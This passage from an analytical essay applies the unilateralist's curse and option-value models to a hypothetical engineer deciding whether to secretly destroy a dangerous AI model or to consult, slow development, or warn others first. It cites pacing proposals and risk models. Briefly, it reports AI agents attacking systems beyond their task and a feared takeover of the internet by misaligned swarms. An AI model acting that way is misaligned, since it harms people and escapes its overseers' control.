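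The curse therefore has its full effect on people who act on their first impression. Rational altruists who reason as if their own choice will be decisive avoid the near-certainty of a harmful act, but in very large groups the chance of one still settles at about 42%, which is high. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so conferring is still worthwhile when there is time for it.

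In a short technical report, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers parties who want the same thing, have equally good evidence and cannot communicate. He proves that the best strategy they could all follow is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone. This is useful under a deadline, because nobody has to negotiate or enforce an agreement. The result is weaker where the strategy involves chance, because one party can then change its odds of acting without making the expected outcome worse. Only its own resolve keeps it to the right odds, and if several parties become bolder together, the strategy protects them less.

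People are bad at this kind of reasoning. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) describes an experiment in which a participant and two computers vote on the colour of a ball from a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones. One computer always votes red, and the other votes for the ball's true colour. The participant wins a prize if the majority is right. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only if the ball is blue, so she should vote blue. About 15% of participants voted blue. The share was 54% when the experimenters explained that a vote would count only if the computers disagreed.

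In an earlier version of the experiment, about three-quarters of participants voted correctly once they had seen the computers disagree. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, conclude that people can learn from an event that has happened but struggle to learn from one they must imagine. Hints and practice did not eliminate the mistake.

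A laboratory game with coloured balls is very different from a decision about AI, but the engineer can still use the clearer wording. In a few minutes, she can imagine learning that all her colleagues considered destroying the model and decided against it, then ask herself what they probably knew. She should not put much faith in her own correction, since 46% of participants given the clearer wording still got the answer wrong. This is a reason to favour simple rules that people agree on in advance, such as a fixed threshold or a law.

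*Contra Scott on SURA* argues for such rules without relying on an estimate of what anyone else has seen. Vitalik Buterin thinks the world would be much worse if everyone fought dirty whenever they were convinced they were right. He borrows the idea of an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, from an older essay by Scott Alexander. Open argument is the main example, whereas violence works equally well for either side. Destroying a model in secret is symmetric, because the credentials work just as well for an engineer who has misjudged the danger.

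Bostrom and colleagues note that someone who judges rules by the effects of their general acceptance could regard restraint as a moral duty for a similar reason. The same rule could also guide someone who judges each act separately, because following it would lead her to the best act more often. Neither argument rules out every exception, but a private belief that time is short is a poor reason to make one, since people who are wrong about the deadline would give the same reason.

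### Ellsberg and the cost of going through channels

The main objection to restraint is that people acting alone may have done net good in the past. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and Ellsberg's leak is one of their examples. His account makes the objection harder to answer, because he regretted not leaking sooner.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, says he "did it the wrong way" by trying proper channels first (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Pentagon Papers Leaker Daniel Ellsberg Praises Snowden, Manning*, 2013). "I wasted years", he says, first within the executive branch and then with Congress, while more than 10,000 Americans and probably more than a million Vietnamese died. His one regret about the release was that he had not made it much earlier, before the war had fully begun, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon Papers leaker encourages US officials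 to disclose documents*. In an article published by Common Dreams (2011), he urged officials with similar knowledge not to repeat his mistake. He wrote that his disclosure would have had to come "before the escalation" to have the effect he hoped for.

For Ellsberg, the chance to leak stayed open for years while its value fell. The engineer fears losing the chance altogether. Delay does harm in either case, but Ellsberg's figures count everyone who died while he tried other routes, so they don't measure how much harm his delay did. Nobody knows how many of those people an earlier leak would have saved, and American troops were still fighting in Vietnam after the papers came out.

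Consulting someone who understood the stakes took Ellsberg about a week, a small part of the delay before publication. In *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, he recalls telling a friend in late September 1969 about a study that revealed a lot of high-level lying. The friend, who had until recently held a top secret clearance, said Ellsberg should put it out. A week later, Ellsberg called back to say he thought he would, and asked for help. The New York Times began publishing extracts in June 1971, more than a year and a half later, as Democracy Now! recalled on the fiftieth anniversary.

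*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, broadens the objection. Its other examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that many forces already discourage people from acting alone, including conformity, loyalty to friends, punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, and that a general principle of conformity would discourage them further. It maintains that people already understand the danger in areas that need special care, such as weapons technology, and that anyone who wants to stop an act should point to the specific harm it would do.

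Bostrom and colleagues reply most fully in the 2013 version, where they call it "embarrassing" that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They offer two explanations of how a harmful bias could have had good results. The first is luck, because centuries of scientific defiance may amount to a single large bet on innovation that paid off even if it was unwise at the time. If so, people should adopt the principle now. The second is that the curse offset excessive deference. If people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse.

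They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote among a wider group, including the American public. This takes no longer than imagining a vote among officials, and it may well give the right answer in his case. But it also makes it easier to imagine the result one wants. The engineer can easily picture a frightened public supporting her, or a hopeful one that wants the cures AI might bring.

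The decisive case better separates Ellsberg from the engineer. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. Ellsberg had regarded leaking as "anathema". If nearly all his colleagues would have stayed silent whatever they thought of the war, their silence was weak evidence that a leak would do harm, and he was right to give his own judgement more weight. The engineer needs to know whether her colleagues are silent for similar reasons, such as fear of dismissal. But if they talk constantly about the dangers of AI, and have considered destroying the model and decided against it, their restraint should count heavily with her.

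Bostrom and colleagues give a less comfortable example of acting before it is too late. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use such a weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but his reason for urgency was weaker than he had believed.

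How much a past example can teach depends on what would have caught a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the original paper's argument but thinks that institutions already manage the curse in much of ordinary life. If a computer search picks out a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects, the researcher should usually pass the molecule on, even if rivals would have dropped it, because later testing exists to find such dangers. Markets similarly let many entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, and a failure does little harm to the rest of society.

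Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention where society has no such safeguards. He lists small risks of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three. Several commenters on the LessWrong post said that acting alone may have served people well until technology made mistakes irreversible. Another answered that people in every era could say the same of their own inventions, which is a fair warning against treating AI as an exception to all past experience. But the engineer can check for safeguards without deciding how unusual her era is. Ellsberg's leak had to pass through newspaper editors, who could read the documents and refuse to print them, but nobody could correct the engineer if she destroyed every copy of the model.

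## The case for buying time instead of acting alone or waiting

Besides destroying the model now or holding back, the engineer could take less drastic steps. Some would give her more time to act, and others would give her better information before that time runs out.

Pindyck's factory example shows how such an act can be worthwhile even when waiting is not. If the firm must build today or never, building is worth $300 on average. Suppose a survey could reveal next year's price today. The firm would build and gain $800 if the price was going to rise, and avoid a $200 loss by not building if it was going to fall. Its average gain would be $400, so the survey is worth up to $100 to a firm that can't wait. Similarly, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves that for a company deciding whether to adopt AI, a limited trial is better than idle waiting exactly when the expected value of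 what the company learns exceeds the trial's cost.

Proposals for buying time work in different ways. Slowing development increases the time available for consultation, and agreeing on rules beforehand means the consultation takes less time. A public warning gives other people the facts and leaves the decision to them.

### Slowing development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four ways in which the United States could start at home:

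- A temporary pause. Companies stop improving their best models, for instance by spending all their compute (computing power) on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies publish nearly all of the safety work, so auditors don't have to judge whether it secretly advances capabilities.
- A lag. Companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
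- A cap on risk. Independent assessors estimate the danger, and no company may run more than, say, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the cap ideal if assessors can apply it competently, but the hardest option to prepare. They think the government could require some form of pacing "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", although preparation would make the pacing cheaper and more effective.

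In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for a slowdown. Amodei cites how quickly AI is now helping to build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step would not slow development by itself, but it would let outsiders verify a slowdown.

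In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland estimates how much time these measures would buy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for its proposal to limit the share of compute that companies spend on capability research.

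| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A six-week delay to one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| A 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Lifland |
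| A 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion comes about a year later | Larsen and Dean |

These are rough estimates with wide uncertainty. The six-week delay buys so little because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland also wants a longer period, but thinks two weeks is worth having and good practice. Two weeks is little time to make AI safe, but it would be long enough for the engineer's colleagues and board to hear her case. She could ask for a hold of that length without destroying anything.

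### Gan's model of a slowdown with a deadline

Whether a year's delay would make AI much safer depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around this unknown. In it, a company divides its growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research produces stronger AI models, which speed up further capability research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous.

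Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control. Its monthly rate is

λ = (h + k × g) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of running the current model for a month, g is the speed at which capability is rising, k is the danger of each unit of new capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each extra 0.69 of knowledge halves the danger. If the monthly rates add up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

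A regulator wants to promise that the monthly rate will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a fixed number of months late. This limit on delay represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator must write the rules without knowing how productive safety research is, so it can guarantee both only if it can rule out very low productivity.

In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The rival needs 12 months to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months. The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the combined ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. With all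 compute devoted to safety at the scenario's baseline productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the baseline (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could stay within both the 30-month limit and the risk ceiling.

Gan also constructs a policy that can keep them. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months, so by then the company has four times as much, and the research that would have taken half of its compute needs only an eighth. It can put the rest into more safety research. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the baseline.

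| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Baseline | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare compute for safety | 69% of baseline | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | Baseline | 2% | 13% |
| The cheapest policy of this type, with 7.5 months of safety research first | Baseline | 8% | 4.1% |

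The main comparison, between 8% and 75%, slightly understates the benefit, because full speed would be even riskier if safety research were only 69% as productive. But under the one-year policy customers get nothing for two and a half years, and even the policy that gives up the least loses about half the value of services over the first two years. Few companies would accept this unless the law required it of their competitors too.

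As Gan makes clear, the percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The Project supplied the 18 months, the rival's 12 months, the three companies and the 75%. It also judged that government caps on each company's risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those caps as equivalent to a year's pause, and infers that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the Project is too hopeful about the caps, the baseline is too high. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk lower, at 5% to 10%. Starting from a lower risk would reduce every risk in the table, but the 57% and 69% thresholds would stay the same if the ceiling fell in proportion.

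### Learning first or later

A pause adds safety knowledge, but it also prolongs the danger from the current model. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the company resumes after the pause exactly as it would have continued. A month's pause then reduces the total danger H by roughly

v = mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. At the start of the scenario, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which is enough to lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Early months are valuable because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little remains for new knowledge to prevent, that an ordinary pause does more harm than good.

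Learning first is still not always best, since stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from today's models may not apply to later ones. In the scenario, neither possibility alone justifies delaying a year's pause by more than about two months. But if productivity triples by the end and half of the early knowledge also goes out of date, the best time to start is a little after month 9, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, an immediate pause lowers the risk to 15%. The company must also start before the monthly danger exceeds the ceiling, because nothing it learns afterward can undo the breach.

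If the three months the engineer thinks she has left are the last three of Gan's scenario, she is at month 15. A pause then would still help slightly if safety research continued at its usual level, and more if safety research got the compute that had been going to capability research. If all the compute went to customers, the pause would make things worse. So someone who expects takeoff very soon has particular reason to care what people do during a pause. These results also assume that the current model keeps running. Switching it off for a while would remove the danger of running it and, unlike destroying it, could be reversed.

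### Agreeing in advance

People can consult each other faster if they have already settled some questions. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines the US president calling an emergency meeting about advanced AI. The president would want to know whether the country could slow down without losing its lead, what exactly companies would agree to, how to verify it and how to use the extra time. Officials who had worked out the answers beforehand could advise the president much sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP) similarly recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would create "option value for international cooperation".

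Larsen and Dean propose that companies start disclosing how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64% goes to capability research and 4% to other research, including safety. If officials later decided to require a slowdown, they could write the law faster because companies would already have tested the accounting.

Parties can also agree on a trigger, an event that obliges them to act or at least reconsider. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), of the research organization RAND, suggest that governments revise their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Nobody then has to persuade the others during an emergency that it has begun. A trigger also weakens the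 unilateralist's curse, since the most alarmed person no longer decides when to act.

A trigger works only if people can agree on whether it has happened. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 AI workdays for each human workday would mean AI does about three-quarters of its research work. But whether AI has automated more than half of the research depends on how much that work is worth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". One limit would be on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a perplexity limit as useful but worse than other proposals, partly because companies could game it. For instance, a company could train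 an extremely capable model on text without the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it was.

RAND's broader advice is to prepare for a range of futures instead of looking for the right date. Sarma and colleagues recommend plans that survive shocks and that people can redirect as events unfold, and they note that preparing for a hard scenario often helps in easier ones. Audited compute records would be useful whether takeoff came next year or in fifteen years, while the engineer's plan to destroy the model depends much more on her being right about the next three months. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also supports preparing under uncertainty, and adds that without preparation, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

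### Warning others

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). By the next morning, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

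The warning's effect is harder to determine. The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) describes industry leaders calling for a coordinated slowdown and legislators trying to suspend AI progress until there is federal oversight. But the open letter shows the movement for a slowdown began before Coxon resigned.

The curse still partly applies to warnings, because one person can issue a warning alone. The most alarmed employee is the most likely to speak out, so the public tends to hear the most alarming view. But listeners can allow for this and ask other employees what they think. Hubinger's reply was good evidence that Coxon was not an outlier. If a warning proves mistaken, people can stop acting on it, whereas nobody can recover a model after someone has destroyed every copy.

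Warnings can still backfire. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's charge that Anthropic is racing because it believes it is the only responsible company. An executive who thinks that way might speed up on hearing that superintelligence is near. Resigning in public would also cost the engineer her credentials, so she could not destroy the model if her warning failed. She could warn her colleagues privately first, although that also carries some risk to her access.

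### Where buying time falls short

Extra time is useful only if people do something with it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn too little from the models available then. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes researchers can learn far more from current models, and that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Larsen and Dean expect the year gained from their cap to be too short by itself, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

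In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous AI model. Under the same assumption, a 21-month lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8 points. The objection therefore holds against delay for its own sake, but it fails if safety research is anywhere near as productive as Gan's baseline assumes. The evidence doesn't yet show whether it is.

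Pacing also needs cooperation. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues that it would not work for one country to slow down alone, and describes how the two could check on each other. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about acting alone. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so Parrack thinks it could slow down without losing much of its advantage. This argument would be weaker if China pooled its compute and American companies could not, or if export controls failed. The United States could probably delay safely for some months under these conditions, but the many years that Lifland wants would almost certainly require an agreement with China.

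Even people who want to cooperate face a practical difficulty. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out, and warns that policymakers will reach for a flawed version if nobody develops a better one now. The AI Futures Project's proposals answer part of this complaint, but the group calls them tentative. The engineer can't slow the industry without others' agreement, which is an obstacle but also protects against her slowing it by mistake.

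Someone who expects takeoff within weeks may object that there is too little time for most of these measures. Congress is unlikely to pass a law that quickly, a treaty would take longer still, and a trigger helps only if people have already agreed on it. Sarma and colleagues concede that events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend if the shortest forecasts are right, though they take this as a reason to hurry. The objection largely holds for measures that depend on governments, but it is much weaker against a request to switch the model off for two weeks, a test that takes an evening, or a warning like Coxon's, which got an answer from inside the company within a day. The engineer has time for all of these in three months, and even in a single night she could call a colleague.

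## How much a given delay costs

Calling a colleague takes an evening, while a full hearing of the engineer's case might take two weeks. Either way, she must weigh what she could learn against the chance of losing the option to act while she learns it. Pindyck's factory is a simple example of this tradeoff. Building at once was worth $300, and waiting a year to see the new price was worth $386. Now suppose there is a probability h that a competitor takes the whole market during that year. Waiting is then worth (1 − h) × $386, so the firm should wait if h is below about 22% and build at once if it is higher.

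### The break-even closing risk

The same comparison works for the engineer. Let A be the expected value of acting now, W the expected value of deciding after a consultation if the window is still open, and h the closing risk. She should wait if

(1 − h)W > A,

so the break-even closing risk is

h* = 1 − A/W.

After the consultation she could still ignore the advice and either act or do nothing, so W is never less than A and never negative. If A is zero or less, she has no reason to act yet, however fast the window is closing.

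Like V in the model of the curse, A and W both measure the difference between acting and never acting. It is easy to forget this and count the catastrophe twice. Suppose a disaster would be worth −1,000 and has a 30% chance of happening if nobody acts, and destroying the model would cut that chance to 20%. Acting is then worth +100, the difference between −200 and −300. If the engineer waits and the window closes, she loses 100 rather than 1,000, because in nine cases out of ten acting would not have changed whether the disaster happened.

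A worse disaster would raise A and W in proportion, so the break-even risk would stay the same.

### Confidence matters as much as the deadline

Bostrom and colleagues do not calculate break-even risks, so the break-even risks below are derived from the normal model behind their thresholds.

Suppose the engineer can consult four advisers whose readings are as reliable as her own, and who could not carry out the act themselves. If her reading is x, she expects the act to be worth x/2. Once she has heard all four, her estimate will be the sum of the five readings divided by six. She can't know that number beforehand, but she can say how it is likely to turn out. It has a normal distribution with mean m = x/2 and a variance of 1/3, because the advice will reduce the variance of her uncertainty from 1/2 to 1/6. She will act only if the new estimate is above zero, so

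W = m × F(m/s) + s × f(m/s),

where s is the square root of 1/3, F is the cumulative normal distribution, as before, and f is its density.

To turn a break-even risk into a deadline, she also needs to know how the risk builds up over time. The simplest assumption is a constant closing rate, which makes the window equally likely to close on any day if it has not closed already. If the median time to closure is M, the closing risk over a delay t is

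h = 1 − 2^(−t/M).

| Her reading | A | W | Chance that the advice stops her | Break-even closing risk | Two weeks of consultation are worthwhile if the median time to closure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 43% | 65% | 9 days |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 19% | 11% | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 4% | 1% | 2.7 years |

With a reading of 0.2, the engineer should spend two weeks asking for advice even if she thinks there is an even chance that the window will close within ten days. With a reading of 2, she should skip the consultation even if her median estimate for when the window closes is two years away. The value of waiting therefore depends on more than how soon she expects the window to close. Confidence in the act removes that value just as imminence does, because a confident person expects to hear nothing that would stop her.

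But the unilateralist's curse distorts confidence. Suppose five people all have the credentials, the act has a true value of −1, and each of them uses the table without allowing for the other four. If the median time to closure is 2.7 years, only someone with a reading above 2 would skip the consultation, and the chance that at least one of the five would do so is less than 1%. That chance rises to 11% at 12 weeks and 46% at 9 days, not far below the 58% for five people who never consult. A deadline of a few months therefore brings back much less of the curse than a very short one, which brings back most of it.

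If the engineer's median is three months, a two-week delay carries a closing risk of about 10%. With a reading of 1, she should consult, but only by a narrow margin. A faster consultation would be better, even if it reached fewer people.

| Plan, with a reading of 1 and a median of three months | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | 0.500 |
| Spend two weeks consulting four advisers | 0.505 |
| Spend one day consulting one adviser | 0.518 |
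| Spend one day consulting four advisers | 0.557 |

One conversation tomorrow is worth more than a thorough consultation that finishes in two weeks. Even with a reading of 2, spending a day asking four people is worthwhile if the median is more than about ten weeks.

The results depend on how much the advisers know. If they share the engineer's mistakes, W falls and she has less reason to wait, but W rises if one of them can tell her what the nearest rival would do. Even a consultation certain to reveal the act's true value would raise the break-even risk for a reading of 1 only from 11% to 17%. The table's figures are also for advisers who have no power to act. If they can act, the correction for the decisive case lowers A as well, possibly below zero.

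### What "three months" could mean

The risk that an opportunity closes during a delay depends on how long the delay is, so knowing that time is short doesn't settle whether to wait. The following figures assume a constant closing rate.

| Median time to closure | One day | Two weeks | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8% | 10% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 2.6% | 16% | 50% |
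| 2 years | 0.1% | 1.3% | 8% | 29% |
| 10 years | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 7% |

Someone whose median estimate is that the window for action will close in two years can reasonably call a year-long moratorium a serious gamble, since there is a 29% chance that the window will close during it. They can't reasonably say the same of a two-week review, for which the chance is 1.3%.

A constant rate is only one way to model uncertainty about when the window will close. Suppose instead the engineer learns that at noon on a day exactly three months away, the company will move the model to a site she can't reach. The closing risk is zero until that moment and then jumps to 100%. She therefore loses nothing by waiting for the next twelve weeks or so, and should use nearly all the time she has, leaving enough to carry out the act.

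When she does not know the date, every day of waiting carries some risk, including the first. How much depends on what she means by three months:

- If the window closes in exactly three months, two weeks carry no closing risk.
- If three months is the median and the closing rate is constant, they carry a risk of 10%.
- If the window will close within three months at the latest, and every day is equally likely, they carry a risk of 15%.

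With a reading of 1 and a break-even risk of 11%, the engineer should consult in the first two cases and act at once in the third. She says she has three months at most, which is closest to the third case, but she has given no reason to think the early days are as dangerous as the late ones. If most of the danger comes near the end, her case looks more like the first.

What she should do after a first round of advice also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the rate is constant, she learns nothing about the closing date from two weeks in which the window stays open, and the median is still three months away. Waiting another two weeks would carry another 10% risk of the window closing, and she would learn little from asking the same four people again. If the window must close by a fixed day, each further delay is riskier than the one before.

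Consulting someone can add to the closing risk. If she takes her case to the board, the company may revoke her credentials the same afternoon. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this, on top of the 10% risk from waiting two weeks. She would then keep her chance to act only 63% of the time, so the closing risk would be 37%, far above her break-even point. Asking an experienced person outside the company would avoid much of that danger, if she could do so without revealing secrets. She should therefore choose whom to ask partly by what they could do with the information.

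### When somebody else could still act

If the engineer lost her credentials, she could no longer act, but others with access still could. Suppose the act would do good, with a true value of +1, and four other people still have access. If each of them acts on any reading above zero, there is only about a 0.06% chance that none of them acts. If they are more careful and require a reading above 1, each has a 50% chance of acting, and the chance that none of them acts rises to about 6%.

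So if an engineer has a 30% chance of losing her access by going to the board, the chance that this leaves a good act undone is about 2% with careful colleagues and 0.02% with eager ones. If she counts the full 30%, she is assuming that nobody else would ever do it. She may be right, as Ellsberg probably was, and then losing her access would be as bad as she fears.

The more colleagues who could also act, the less a good act depends on any one person hurrying. If the company copied the model to a secure site, everyone would lose their chance at the same time, so colleagues could help only before then. If the act would do harm, their access brings back the unilateralist's curse, but the engineer could reduce that danger by raising her doubts with them before anyone acts.

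### When waiting is also irreversible

So far, the only thing the engineer could lose by waiting was the chance to act. But AI development continues while she consults. The company may train a stronger model, release the current one to the public or hand more of its research to AI, and the results may be irreversible.

The OECD chapter raised the same problem for climate policy, where both the spending and the damage may be permanent. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) analyses the tension between the two when a government is still learning about the damage. Pommeret and Prieur write in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that the two irreversibilities "pull in opposite directions".

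*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows how large each effect can be. In its main example, a government can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, but this may rise or fall unpredictably. If the government simply compared expected costs and benefits, it would act once annual damage per ton reached $16. But it can never recover the money, and the damage may turn out smaller than it feared, so it does best to wait until the damage reaches $32. If the uncertainty were twice as large, it should wait until the damage reaches about $60.

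These figures assume that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If none did, the damage from waiting would be permanent, and by Pindyck's formula the government should act at about $21 instead of $32. Irreversible harm is a reason to act earlier, but depending on the numbers, the benefit of delaying irreversible spending can outweigh it. Pindyck reports that an earlier model of Kolstad's gave an ambiguous answer as soon as some of a policy's cost was unrecoverable.

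The government in Pindyck's model can keep its option for as long as it likes, so it can be more patient than the engineer. But Pindyck also mentions work by Narain and Fisher on a catastrophe that may arrive at random, and writes that this kind of uncertainty "simply increases the effective discount rate". A constant risk that the chance to act will close has a similar effect. If the median time until it closes is two years, the value of a future chance to act falls as fast as it would at an interest rate of about 35% a year. If the median is three months, the equivalent rate is about 277%. At such rates, a delay is worthwhile only if the news arrives quickly.

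Suppose continuing damage over two weeks of further development would permanently reduce what the engineer's act could achieve by 0.05. She loses that 0.05 by waiting if she goes on to act, but loses nothing if the advice persuades her not to, since the damage would have happened anyway. With a reading of 1, this lowers W from 0.56 to 0.52 and the break-even closing risk from 11% to 4%. If the loss were about 0.08, roughly a sixth of what she expects the act to be worth, two weeks of consultation would no longer be worthwhile even if the window were certain to stay open.

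Gradual losses can therefore be as strong a reason to hurry as the fear of losing the chance altogether, as they were in Ellsberg's case. But to hurry for this reason, the engineer would need evidence of something specific the company is about to do in the next two weeks that she could prevent now and couldn't repair later, not just evidence that AI keeps advancing.

A reversible act avoids much of the problem. If somebody could switch the model off for two weeks, stopping the damage and keeping the window open, the engineer could hear her advisers first. With a reading of 1 and a three-month median, such a pause would be better than both acting and waiting as long as it reduced expected value by less than about 0.057, or 11% of the expected value of destroying the model.

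The engineer must also count the benefits her own act would delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that successful superintelligence could prevent many such deaths. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery. A patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but each day of waiting adds a small risk of dying from the disease. He cites Binder's (2021) rule that the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. For example, if the chance of success is 80% and rising by four percentage points a year, its proportional growth is 5% a year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as other dangers would destroy less than 5% of what is at stake each year.

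Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that waits of more than a few years are seldom best unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He notes that someone who also counts future generations could favour a very long delay if it lowered the risk of extinction. Whichever view the engineer takes, the deaths that a lost year of progress would cause count against destroying the model and belong in A and W. They are not a reason to skip the consultation, since her advisers might, if anything, remind her of them.

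In *The Value of Waiting*, the technology policy economist Will Rinehart (2025) argues against hasty AI laws. He compares a regulator's power to act later with a firm's option to invest later, and thinks rushed legislation would waste that power. Critics reply that the risks are too high and the pace too fast to wait. Rinehart answers that the United States already has more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. This is a good answer where those powers would still work after the harm appeared, as they might with a defective product. For existential risks, he says detection is more important than prevention. But detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond, and someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks it won't.

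### The last chance in law

International lawyers have long argued about when a state may use force before an enemy attacks. A state that waits for certainty may lose the ability to defend itself. An engineer faces a similar problem, although the lawyers' rules do not apply to engineers.

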